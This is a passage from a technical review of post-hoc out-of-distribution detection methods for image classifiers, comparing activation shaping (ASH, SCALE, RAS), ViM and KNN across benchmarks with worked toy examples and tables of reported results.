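| ReAct | 92.95 | 89.47 | 94.95 | 84.47 |
| ASH-P | 89.04 | 87.34 | 95.22 | 82.71 |
| ASH-B | 95.06 | 92.13 | 96.02 | 88.04 |
| ASH-S | 95.12 | 90.95 | 96.61 | 90.02 |

ResNet-50 is a widely used image network, and MobileNetV2 is a smaller one designed for phones. On ResNet-50, ASH-S also cut the FPR95 to 22.80%. These results do not include ViM, or KNN on its own. Djurisic and colleagues also tested KNN on CIFAR-10, using features that had passed through ASH. With ASH-S at the 80th percentile, the FPR95 fell only from 28.49% to 26.90%.

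The reported results use the best-performing percentiles, which on ImageNet were 60 for ASH-P, 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S. The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing them, so the results are probably a little optimistic. The choice hardly matters for ASH-S on ResNet-50, where the AUROC was still 93.33% at the 70th percentile, but it matters more on other networks. On DenseNet-121, also an ImageNet network, ASH-B scored 93.34% at the 90th percentile but 87.35% at the 65th, slightly below plain energy. On VGG-16, ASH-S at the 90th percentile improved on energy by less than a point, while ASH-B at the 65th improved on it by four.

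One experiment suggests that much of the useful information lies in which units survive pruning. Djurisic and colleagues replaced the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10 and still got an AUROC of 90.80% on ImageNet, well above the energy score's. They could only conjecture why ASH works, and invited other researchers to explain it.

### ASH-S on the toy classifier

The toy classifier from the previous section shows how the multiplier can go wrong. It has four features, copies the first three as its logits and ignores the fourth. With p = 50, ASH-S keeps the two largest activations of each input:

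| Input | Features | s1/s2 | Multiplier | New logits | −E before | −E after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (ID) | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 8/7 | 3.14 | 15.7, 6.3, 0 | 5.07 | 15.7 |
| u (OOD) | 5, 2, 1, 4 | 12/9 | 3.79 | 19.0, 0, 0 | 5.07 | 19.0 |
| w (OOD) | 3, 3, 0, 0 | 6/6 | 2.72 | 8.2, 8.2, 0 | 3.72 | 8.8 |

ASH-S widens the gap between x and w, as intended. But it also ranks the OOD input u as more in-distribution than x, which is ID, whereas plain energy gave them the same score. The ignored fourth feature still counts towards both sums. In u, it also pushes the activation of 2 below the threshold, so pruning removes a larger share of the total and the multiplier increases.

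ASH-B also ranks x and u in the wrong order, with scores of 4.70 for x and 6.00 for u. ASH-P ranks them correctly, but only narrowly, at 5.05 and 5.01. ReAct gives x and u the same score for any value of c, because it treats each activation separately and the only activation that differs between them has no effect on the logits.

Doubling every feature leaves s1/s2 unchanged, so ASH-S keeps the energy score's sensitivity to amplitude.

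### Does the gain come from pruning or scaling?

ASH-S both prunes and scales activations. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, separated the two steps. Their method, SCALE, uses the same multiplier as ASH-S but applies it to all activations without pruning any. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the AUROC of scaling alone rose with the percentile up to the 85th. The AUROC of pruning alone fell steadily, and that of ASH-S was between the two.

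They explain this by the share of the total activation that comes from the largest activations, q = s2/s1 at a given percentile. The multiplier is exp(1/q), so a smaller share means a larger boost. Scaling should help if q is smaller for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, because ID scores then rise by more. Pruning should hurt under the same condition, because it removes the fraction 1 − q of the total, which is then larger for ID inputs.

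Xu and colleagues derive the condition from two assumptions:

- The activations of an input follow a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero.
- The ratio μ/σ is higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs.

They then prove that q is smaller for ID inputs over some range of percentiles. Intuitively, when the mean is large compared with the spread, the activations are nearly equal and the top 15% hold little more than 15% of the total, but when the mean is relatively small, a few peaks hold much of the total. This fits the peaks that Sun, Guo and Li saw for OOD photographs. ReAct cuts these peaks down, while SCALE gives a bigger boost to inputs without them.

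The assumptions have modest support. A chi-squared test did not reject the Gaussian shape, with average p-values between 0.083 and 0.296, but failing to reject it is only weak evidence that it holds. The result doesn't contradict the normality test in the KNN paper, which was applied to feature vectors across the inputs of a class rather than to the activations within a single input. The proof also drops a term that may not be small and uses a first-order approximation, so it's better to treat its conclusion as a hypothesis about q.

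That hypothesis is easy to test on other data. The test records the penultimate activations of held-out ID inputs and some OOD inputs, computes q for each at the intended percentile, and compares the averages. The theory predicts that scaling will help if the average q is lower for the ID inputs and hurt if it is higher. In the toy example, q is 0.875 for x, 1 for w and 0.75 for u, so the condition holds against w and fails against u, which matches the scores. However, the test needs OOD examples, and its result may differ between kinds of OOD input.

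Xu and colleagues compared the methods on OpenOOD, a shared set of image benchmarks, and chose the 85th percentile using a validation set. On near-OOD photographs, SCALE had an AUROC of 81.36%, ASH-S 79.63%, MSP 76.02% and energy 75.89%. On far-OOD photographs, SCALE and ASH-S were nearly equal, at 96.53% and 96.47%, and ASH-S was slightly ahead on Textures. They left KNN and ViM out of the post-hoc comparison. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 76.18% with SCALE and fell to 75.51% with ASH-S. Xu and colleagues regard the unchanged accuracy with SCALE as guaranteed. This is slightly too strong, because SCALE multiplies the features but not the bias, which could change the top class in a close case.

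Scaling seems to produce most of ASH's gain on ImageNet. The claim that pruning hurts is less certain, because ASH-P outperformed the plain energy score in all four columns of Djurisic and colleagues' results. The two studies used different OOD sets, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### When activations can be negative

Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested SCALE's condition on the four main OpenOOD set-ups. All four networks end in a ReLU, so their penultimate activations are never negative. In three of them, μ/σ was higher for OOD inputs than for ID inputs, the reverse of what the theory requires, and q was then higher for ID inputs at most percentiles.

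Networks without a final ReLU have a further problem because their activations can be negative. In ASH-S and SCALE, non-negative activations make s1 at least as large as s2, which keeps the multiplier at or above e, about 2.72. With negative activations, the ratio s1/s2 no longer measures how the activation is spread. For example, if the features are (5, 2, −1, −5), then at the 50th percentile s1 is 1 and s2 is 7, so the multiplier is only 1.15. Changing the −5 to −7 makes s1 negative and lowers the multiplier to 0.87, which shrinks the activations. The problem is common, since only two of the ten top-scoring ImageNet networks that Guglielmo and Masana list have non-negative penultimate activations. Recurrent networks for sensor data often end in units that range from −1 to 1, so they would have it too.

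Their remedy, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), keeps the order of the activations and discards their sizes. To set it up, sort the activations of each ID training input and average the sorted lists, which gives a reference profile. For a new input, replace its largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. Then compute the energy score as usual. RAS needs some ID data, though not labels, and has no percentile to tune. The other methods in the comparison used settings tuned on held-out OOD data. Average AUROCs (in %) were:

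| Training set and network | Energy | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-B | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00 | 89.31 | 89.47 | 77.50 | 82.90 | 85.18 | 90.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15 | 80.52 | 80.34 | 79.79 | 81.52 | 81.29 | 82.09 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51 | 88.13 | 88.02 | 89.24 | 90.51 | 90.29 | 89.51 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 87.15 | 85.44 | 88.75 | 89.68 | 90.42 | 86.55 |
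| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 84.27 | 63.24 | 47.50 | 56.18 | 59.05 | 83.78 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.36 | 77.87 | 31.68 | 31.01 | 32.59 | 60.10 | 83.31 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 | 80.85 | 16.89 | 65.33 | 26.86 | 65.22 | 84.86 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 79.12 | 22.32 | 52.57 | 22.68 | 68.64 | 81.48 |

The first four rows are the set-ups with non-negative activations. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the ConvNeXt networks are recent convolutional designs, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

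On the last three networks, ASH-S falls as low as 22.68%, far below chance. The broken ratio, which Guglielmo and Masana blame, can't fully explain the failure, because ASH-P never uses the ratio and does just as badly. SCALE does use it, yet stays within ten points of plain energy on all three networks and even beats it on ConvNeXt-B. Pruning therefore looks like the larger problem. ASH deletes the most negative values first, but a strongly negative activation can be good evidence for a class whose weight for that unit is also negative.

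SCALE's condition also predicts the results for non-negative activations rather poorly. It held in only one of the first four set-ups, yet SCALE beat energy in three of them, so scaling must have helped at least twice when the condition failed. Tuning may have found percentiles at which q happened to favour scaling. A ReLU at the end of the network doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since ASH-S scored seven points below energy on CIFAR-10. The original ASH paper reported a two-point gain, but it used a different network and other OOD sets.

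RAS has the lowest FPR95 in every row except ResNet-50, but it trails another method on AUROC in three rows. On ImageNet, it hardly changes the mean scores. The gap between the mean ID and OOD scores shrinks from 4.85 to 4.39, but both sets of scores become less spread out, so they overlap less.

Keeping only the order of the features can make different inputs identical, a problem the toy classifier exaggerates. If the reference profile comes from x alone, u becomes (5, 1, 0, 2) and scores 5.02, just below x's 5.07. But w, the input that MSP detects most easily, becomes (5, 2, 1, 0) if ties keep their original order, which makes it identical to x. A faint copy of x also becomes identical to x. Near-ties should matter less with thousands of features, but RAS discards amplitude in any network.

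Another fix, *AdaSCALE* (2025), keeps the scaling but adapts it to each input. It changes the input slightly, measures how far the activations move, and adjusts the percentile accordingly. In Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, one version beat RAS by about one point of AUROC on both ConvNeXt networks and the transformer. However, it needs an extra backward pass for each input, and it scored 86.70% on CIFAR-10, still below plain energy.

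Guglielmo and Masana also ran a test that counted images under changed conditions as ID. On ImageNet, the average AUROC was 76.25% for ASH, 69.06% for ViM, 67.71% for MSP and 66.34% for KNN.

### Shaping functions with more parameters

ReAct applies the same function to every activation, with one parameter, the limit c. Later methods use more flexible curves. The basic form of *VRA* (2023) has two parameters, a lower threshold below which activations become zero and an upper limit that caps large ones. It combines ReAct's clipping with a fixed-threshold version of ASH's pruning. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) treats ReAct and VRA as approximations to one optimal curve, which flips the sign of small activations instead of setting them to zero as VRA does.

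Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the best curve depends on the OOD data. They derive curves by maximising the difference between the ID and OOD distributions of the shaped features, while penalising information that isn't needed to tell the two apart. They find that removing small activations suits OOD features with heavy tails, and clipping large ones suits noisy OOD data. In practice, they use a piecewise linear function (PLF) with seven parameters and set its breakpoints at quantiles of the features. They report that it ranked in the top three of 21 methods on every image dataset and network they tried.

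With seven parameters, a curve can fit the validation data more closely. But a tuned curve can transfer badly, as when Mondal and Sundaramoorthi's piecewise linear detector fell below chance on a second day of radio recordings. None of these curves would separate x from u in the toy example, and neither would ReAct.

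## How does virtual-logit matching work?

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) can separate x from u because it adds a penalty to the energy score when an input's features point in directions that the training data rarely use. The method (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines information from the features and the logits. Scores based on logits don't reflect changes in the features that the last layer ignores, and scores based only on distances in feature space leave out how strongly the features support each class.

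Both weaknesses appeared on BiT, a ResNet variant trained on ImageNet. On Textures, the best score that used only the network's outputs had an AUROC of 86.92%, while a simple measure of unusual features reached 97.66%. On iNaturalist, the best output-based score reached 92.95%, while the feature-based measure reached 76.76%. Wang and colleagues suggest that class evidence matters more on iNaturalist because its plants differ only subtly from ImageNet classes.

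### Which directions count as unusual?

An earlier score, NuSA, measures how much of a feature vector lies in the last layer's null space, the directions that the layer ignores. It had an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures. ViM instead uses the directions in which the training data hardly extend. Wang and colleagues' Residual score, which uses only these directions, reached 97.66% on Textures.

In the toy classifier the two options coincide, because the fourth feature has zero weight and also stays near zero in training, but they can differ in a real network. Suppose a sound classifier had a feature that tracked loudness and gave it no weight, and its training data included both loud and quiet recordings. A null-space score would penalise variation in loudness, but ViM would not.

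### The calculation

With logits z = Wh + b, as before, the procedure is:

1. Compute o = −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W (the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square), and subtract o from every feature vector.
2. Stack the shifted training features as the rows of a matrix X and find the D eigenvectors of XᵀX with the largest eigenvalues. The space they span is the principal subspace.
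3. For each input, remove the part of h − o that lies in the principal subspace. The remainder is the residual, r, and its length is the residual norm, ‖r‖.
4. Divide the average largest logit on the training data by the average residual norm on the same data. This gives the matching constant, α.
5. Append α‖r‖ to the real logits as the "virtual logit", apply softmax, and read the probability of this extra class. A high probability suggests an OOD input.

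The first step moves the origin to a point o where the logits are zero, so that z = W(h − o) with no bias term. The toy classifier has no bias, so o is zero. If its bias were (1, 0, 0), o would be (−1, 0, 0, 0), and x would shift from (5, 2, 1, 0) to (6, 2, 1, 0), whose first three coordinates are the new logits. The shift removes the bias exactly only if the rows of W, one per class, are linearly independent. That's impossible when there are more classes than features, as in some of the transformers that Wang and colleagues tested.

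The second step closely resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which normally centres the data on their mean instead of on o. The residual norm is then a reconstruction error and can serve as a detector by itself. A later section describes a PCA-based test on time series that uses it this way.

The matching constant α is necessary because softmax is sensitive to scale. Suppose the largest logit averages 10 and the residual norm averages 0.5. An unscaled virtual logit would typically contribute e^0.5, or 1.6, to a sum that already contains e^10, or about 22,000. With α = 20, the virtual logit also averages 10.

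Because of this matching, a typical ID input has a virtual logit about as large as its top real logit, so its virtual-class probability can be close to 0.5. That value does not mean the input has a 50% chance of being OOD.

### Why ViM is the energy score with a penalty

Write v for the virtual logit α‖r‖ and S for the sum of exp(z_j) over the real classes. The probability of the virtual class is

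p = exp(v) / (S + exp(v)).

Then 1/p − 1 = S / exp(v), and taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives

−log(1/p − 1) = α‖r‖ − log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The left side always increases with p, so both forms rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. The last term, including its minus sign, is the energy E(x). Reversing the sign of the whole expression gives ViM as a familiarity score, −E(x) − α‖r‖.

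For the extreme inputs in the proof by Hein and colleagues, the residual norm and the largest logit both eventually grow roughly in proportion to the distance, so ViM will reject the input in the end if α‖r‖ grows faster than the largest logit. Unlike MSP and energy, ViM can catch such inputs, but it is not guaranteed to.

### ViM on the toy classifier

If the first three coordinates span the principal subspace, the residual norm is the absolute value of the fourth feature. This example uses α = 2.

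| Input | Residual norm | Virtual logit | Log-sum-exp of real logits | Virtual-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (ID) | 0 | 0 | 5.07 | 0.006 |
| u (OOD) | 4 | 8 | 5.07 | 0.95 |
| w (OOD) | 0 | 0 | 3.72 | 0.024 |

ViM easily detects u, which MSP and energy can't distinguish from x and which ASH-S ranks as more familiar than x. It barely detects the other OOD input, w, because w lies entirely inside the principal subspace and ViM can only use its lower energy score. A threshold of 0.03 would accept w as in-distribution.

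An α of 2 keeps the arithmetic simple but is unrealistically small. If the fourth feature has an average size of 0.1 in training and the largest logit averages 5, the rule gives α = 50. A typical member of x's class, such as (5, 2, 1, 0.1), then has a virtual logit of 5 and a probability of 0.48. The probability for w stays at 0.024, so w now looks more familiar than an ordinary ID input. If w also had a fourth feature of 0.1, its probability would be 0.78 and ViM would rank it correctly. An unusually small residual can therefore make ViM miss an input that the logits alone would detect.

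### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues also built a new OOD test set, OpenImage-O, because they thought the existing ones were too narrow or too noisy. Sets built around one theme, such as Textures, may favour a method that suits that theme, and sets selected by class label can include ID images by accident. They started from the 125,436 test images of OpenImage-v3, which came from Flickr without a predefined list of classes. At least two people checked each image against the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked most likely. The final set contains the 17,632 images that the labellers agreed were OOD.

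The other test sets were iNaturalist, Textures without four categories that overlap with ImageNet, and ImageNet-O, a collection of images selected to fool detectors. The AUROCs (in %) were:

| Score | OpenImage-O, BiT | Textures, BiT | iNaturalist, BiT | ImageNet-O, BiT | Average, BiT | Average, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.16 | 79.80 | 87.92 | 57.12 | 77.25 | 89.40 |
| Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 | 94.90 |
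| KL Matching | 88.96 | 86.92 | 92.95 | 65.68 | 83.63 | 90.89 |
| ReAct | 88.94 | 90.64 | 91.45 | 67.07 | 84.53 | 95.11 |
| Residual | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 | 92.93 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 | 86.62 | 96.02 |
| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 | 96.23 |

KL Matching compares the softmax output with the average output for each class. ViT, a transformer, was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The comparison of detectors did not include KNN or ASH.

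On BiT, ViM beat both of the scores it combines, energy and Residual, on every dataset. Its average FPR95 was 41.46%, compared with 53.34% for Mahalanobis, the next best. On ViT, its AUROC was only 0.2 points higher than Mahalanobis's. Wang and colleagues tested four more networks, two convolutional (RepVGG and ResNet-50d) and two transformers (Swin and DeiT). ViM had the highest average AUROC on all four, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, but its average FPR95 on DeiT was 69.95%, worse than MSP's 66.43%.

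Much of ViM's lead on BiT comes from Textures and ImageNet-O, and there are reasons to discount both. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the usual OOD sets for objects from ImageNet classes. They found such objects in about 20% of the images from both ImageNet-O and the reduced version of Textures, but in only 4.9% of those from OpenImage-O and 2.5% of those from iNaturalist. ImageNet-O also disadvantages confidence scores, because its creators chose images on which a ResNet-50 was highly confident. On the two cleaner sets, the average AUROC on BiT is 90.4% for ViM, 91.0% for KL Matching and 90.2% for ReAct. ViM still leads energy there by nearly six points, so the residual does help.

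Wang and colleagues suspect that ViM did less well on iNaturalist because its images have small residuals. The average residual norm was 4.65 on iNaturalist, 5.04 on OpenImage-O, 5.16 on ImageNet-O and 8.16 on Textures. This explanation fits the toy input w, but it can't fully explain the results, because OpenImage-O and ImageNet-O have nearly equal residuals and ViM improved on energy by 7 points on one and 20 on the other.

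### A less favourable test

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, one of the near-OOD sets mentioned earlier, by checking each of its 5,879 images themselves. They computed FPR95 separately for its 64 classes and averaged the results (in %, lower is better):

| Network | Earlier training on a larger dataset | MSP | Energy | KNN | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-384 | ImageNet-21K | 51.9 | 36.9 | 62.7 | 32.6 |
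| BiT-m | ImageNet-21K | 67.8 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 40.7 |
| BiT-s | none | 78.8 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 73.5 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 72.4 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 78.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 63.2 | 61.5 | 73.8 | 89.2 |

The comparison covered 26 networks and did not include ASH. ViM had a lower FPR95 than MSP on 17 networks, though by only 0.1 points on one, and a higher FPR95 on the other nine. Its largest gains were on networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Among the 12 networks without that pretraining, it did worse than MSP on five and never improved on it by more than about eight points. On BiT-s, which belongs to the family where Wang and colleagues reported their largest gains, ViM's AUROC was 77.9%, compared with 80.1% for MSP.

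Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ViM depends on the quality of the features it receives, and these results fit that limitation. The EfficientNet result shows that pretraining doesn't reliably fix the problem. Many sensor classifiers are trained from scratch on modest datasets, so the rows without pretraining are probably the better guide to how well ViM would work with them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple synthetic images that any detector ought to reject. With a ConvNeXt network, with or without pretraining, ViM accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while MSP rejected them all. These images may be real counterparts of w, with weak class evidence but a small residual. A failed sensor channel that outputs a constant value might cause the same problem, and this is easy to test.

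### Choosing the subspace dimension

Wang and colleagues suggest setting D to the number of classes, because each class may occupy roughly one direction in feature space. If there are fewer features than classes, they recommend a value between a third and two thirds of the number of features, N. In their experiments, they used D = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and D = 512 for the rest. Performance on BiT and ViT changed little over a wide range of D. Multiplying α by various factors didn't help overall, although it improved the results on some OOD sets.

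ViM needs little tuning. Krumpl and colleagues searched over several values of k for KNN and several percentiles for ASH, but did not search over any settings for ViM. It also needs little memory and computation. For a network with 2,048 features and D = 1,000, the matrix that extracts the residual is about 9 MB, roughly a thousandth the size of the full KNN bank on ImageNet. Once the features were available, Wang and colleagues scored all of OpenImage-O in 1.49 seconds on an ordinary processor.

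### Small networks and small datasets

ViM requires the principal subspace dimension D to be smaller than the feature dimension N. If D equals N, every residual is zero, α is undefined, and only the energy score remains. The default values of D for images would cause this in many networks for sensor signals. The radio classifier of Yao and colleagues, for example, has 128 features, far fewer than the smaller default of 512. Setting D to the number of classes works better there, because 37 classes leave 91 directions for the residual.

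The principal subspace also has to be estimated from enough data. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 training images, or about 100 per feature on a network with 2,048 features. The same ratio would require about 12,500 examples for 128 features, although they didn't test how few would be enough. If there are D or fewer training examples, the subspace can contain all of them, which makes every training residual zero. With slightly more examples, the subspace still fits them more closely than new ID inputs, so α is too large. Comparing the average residual norm on training and held-out ID data would reveal this problem, and computing α on the held-out data should reduce it.

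A narrow penultimate layer probably makes the residual less reliable, even when D is smaller than N. If an OOD input's features pointed in a random direction, a layer with 2,048 features and D = 1,000 would leave an average of 51% of the feature vector's squared length in the residual. The standard deviation would be only 1.6 percentage points, so almost every such input would have a large residual. With 16 features and D = 8, the average would be 50% but the standard deviation would be 17 points, so some inputs would have small residuals by chance. Real OOD features don't point in random directions, and a narrow layer may have no unused directions if distinguishing the classes requires all of its features. This is an inference from the method's geometry. Wang and colleagues tested only large image networks, and a small sensor network could do better or worse than this suggests.

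## How large and how stable are the gains on images?

The papers that introduced KNN, ASH and ViM used different networks and test sets, so their reported gains over MSP aren't directly comparable. OpenOOD, the benchmark on which Xu and colleagues tested SCALE, puts all four detectors through the same test. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, ran nearly 40 methods on it. They trained a ResNet-18 three times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and used one publicly available ResNet-50 for the full ImageNet. They chose settings such as KNN's k on a validation set that included OOD images. The AUROCs (in %) were:

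| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 77.76 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 82.40 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 80.58 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 81.70 | 78.68 | 91.26 | 72.08 | 92.68 |

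On far-OOD images, the three newer detectors beat MSP in 11 of 12 comparisons, by between 1 and 10.5 points. On near-OOD images, they beat it in only three of nine, and never by more than 2.6 points. ViM scored lower than MSP on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100 (74.98% against 80.27%). So most of the gain is on images that clearly differ from the training data.

The ranking also reverses between datasets. On CIFAR-10, KNN is best on near-OOD images and ViM on far-OOD images, while ASH is about 12 points worse than MSP on both. On ImageNet, ASH is the best of the four on both, and KNN is the worst on near-OOD images. The larger network used for ImageNet can't be the whole reason, because ASH also leads on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, where the network is a ResNet-18. Image size can't be the whole reason either, because ASH beats MSP by almost three points on CIFAR-100, where the images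 are as small as in CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR classifiers differ in number of classes and accuracy (95% on CIFAR-10, 77% on CIFAR-100). Either might matter, but the benchmark wasn't designed to separate their effects.

Retraining the network changes some of these results more than others. Over three training runs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the far-OOD AUROC was 0.14 points for KNN and 2.58 for ASH. The ImageNet results come from a single network, so they have no such standard deviation.

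The gains over MSP are smaller on OpenOOD than in the original papers. Averaged over OpenOOD's two near-OOD and three far-OOD sets for ImageNet, the gain is 7.2 points for ASH, 2.9 for ViM and 1.0 for KNN. In the original ImageNet results, the gains were 13.1 points for ASH-S on a ResNet-50, 13.7 for ViM on BiT and 2.4 for KNN on an ordinary ResNet-50. Part of the drop for ASH may be due to the version tested. Its OpenOOD average of 88.7% matches the figure Guglielmo and Masana report for ASH-B, and ASH-S does about a point better. For ViM, the network also differs. But most of the remaining difference probably comes from the test sets, since the original papers used few images as hard as those in OpenOOD's near-OOD sets.

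Zhang and colleagues sorted ImageNet's OOD sets into near and far by how badly detectors performed on them, because the 1,000 classes are too varied to separate similar subjects clearly from dissimilar ones. Detectors are therefore expected to do worse on the near-OOD sets. The newer detectors also lose their advantage over MSP on these sets, which is more informative because the grouping doesn't guarantee it.

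Changing the image conditions lowers AUROC by more than a better detector raises it. Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test, counting corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes as ID. MSP's AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD images. Most other detectors lost more than ten points on the near-OOD sets.

### Known objects in the OOD test sets

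Some of these scores also depend on mistakes in the test data. As the previous section described, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked samples of 400 images from popular OOD sets for objects that belong to ImageNet classes. Places had the highest share of images with such objects, at 59.5%, followed by Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, at 57.0%. Places is one of the four sets in the main ImageNet tests of ReAct and KNN. The share was 41.6% in SSB-Hard, which makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD group for ImageNet.

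Some of the overlap is in the labels. For example, Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". The rest comes from ImageNet objects that happen to appear in the images. One image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contains oranges, and "orange" is a class. A strong transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the benchmark counted an error. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark counted the image as correctly rejected.

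Suppose a detector separates truly OOD images perfectly but treats images with ID objects like any other ID image. On SSB-Hard, it would correctly rank all comparisons between ID images and the 58.4% of OOD test images that are truly OOD, and half of those with the other 41.6%, for an AUROC of 79.2%. Its FPR95 would be about 39.5%, because it would accept 95% of the test images with ID objects as ID.

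On Places, the same ideal detector would reach only 70.3%, but in the KNN paper's comparison plain energy scored 82.86% and MSP 79.76%. They can only have exceeded the ideal detector by giving low scores to many images that contain ID objects. Whether that is a fault depends on the definition of OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no ID object is visible anywhere in it, and under that definition these results come partly from the classifier failing to recognise things it should know. A user who cares about the main subject, however, might be happy to have the flying fox rejected.

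Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how the contamination affected comparisons by removing the ID images from four of the sets and retesting MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained transformer. Both improved, and Mahalanobis improved more. FPR95 fell by 25.6% for MSP and 33.2% for Mahalanobis on Species, and by 19.6% and 26.3% on Places (apparently in percentage points). Cleaning widened the gap between the two methods without reversing their order. On Species, more than 85% of the images that one strong detector wrongly accepted contained ID objects.

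KNN and ViM both did worse than MSP on NINCO, the study's clean replacement set, with an ordinary ResNet-50, as the previous section's table showed. This agrees with OpenOOD's near-OOD results for the same type of network, so contamination in SSB-Hard can't fully explain why KNN and ViM do worse than MSP in OpenOOD. Across 26 networks, the only methods that improved on MSP fairly consistently were a relative version of the Mahalanobis distance and a score based on cosine similarity to the class means. The study did not test ASH.

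### The training recipe

Two networks with the same architecture and the same training images can still suit different detectors. Krumpl and colleagues tested this with 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. These included the original recipe, altered training images, self-supervised and contrastive learning, adversarial training (which teaches a network to resist deliberately manipulated images) and modern recipes designed for high accuracy. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors, including MSP, KNN, ASH and ViM, on every network and retuned the settings for each network. The test sets were near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, "extreme" OOD sets of digits and clothing, and a set of simple synthetic images.

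A network's classification accuracy was a poor guide to how well detectors worked on it. Three networks with accuracies between 77.4% and 77.7% had quite different AUROCs, averaged over all detectors and OOD sets. The average was 89.72% for AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, 84.13% for MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels, and 79.07% for a modern recipe called A3. The most accurate network, trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, reached 80.92% accuracy but averaged only 74.33% AUROC.

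ReAct is an example of how a recipe can reverse a ranking. The table gives the FPR95 (lower is better) of ReAct and of a detector that uses only the largest logit, with OOD images from iNaturalist.

| Recipe | Largest logit (%) | ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| MixUp | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with further regularisation. ReAct goes from 14 points ahead of the largest logit to 11 points behind it. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to the newer recipes, which change the pattern of feature activations that ReAct's clipping exploits. With TorchVision 2, the features are much less spread out than with the original recipe, and the share of activations close to zero is more than a hundred times as high.

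ASH also performed at or near its best on the original network. It still ranked among the top five detectors on average over all 56 networks, while MSP was among the lower-ranked ones. So ASH often works well, but its results vary a lot between recipes. KNN was more stable, which makes sense because it doesn't depend on a particular pattern of large and small activations. A test on four differently trained transformers showed a similar contrast. However, KNN's results on NINCO show that a stable detector isn't necessarily a good one.

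Krumpl and colleagues also split the ID images into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. MSP separated the correctly classified images from OOD images with an average AUROC of 90.72%, but the misclassified ones with only 67.70%. For KNN, the figures were 89.13% and 83.96%. MSP therefore confuses hard but familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones much more often than KNN does. But MSP is much better at detecting the classifier's mistakes on ID images, with an AUROC of 84.75% against 63.15% for KNN. A user who wants to catch unreliable answers of any kind may well prefer MSP.

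Changing the training recipe can also improve detection. In OpenOOD, retraining with AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.17% to 82.16%, a gain of four points, compared with about two from replacing MSP with ASH on the original network. AugMix raised MSP by only 1.5 points, so its benefit depends on the detector. RegMixup, another augmentation, improved MSP slightly on ImageNet-200 but lowered ASH's near-OOD AUROC by three points. Zhang and colleagues did not report KNN or ViM in this comparison.

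### Convolutional networks and transformers

For ASH, architecture seems to matter at least as much as the recipe. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, the two best post-hoc detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The transformers are about five points more accurate than the ResNet-50 at classifying ImageNet, but they had no clear advantage at detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because researchers designed most post-hoc detectors for convolutional networks. Guglielmo and Masana later found that ASH performed below chance on some architectures.

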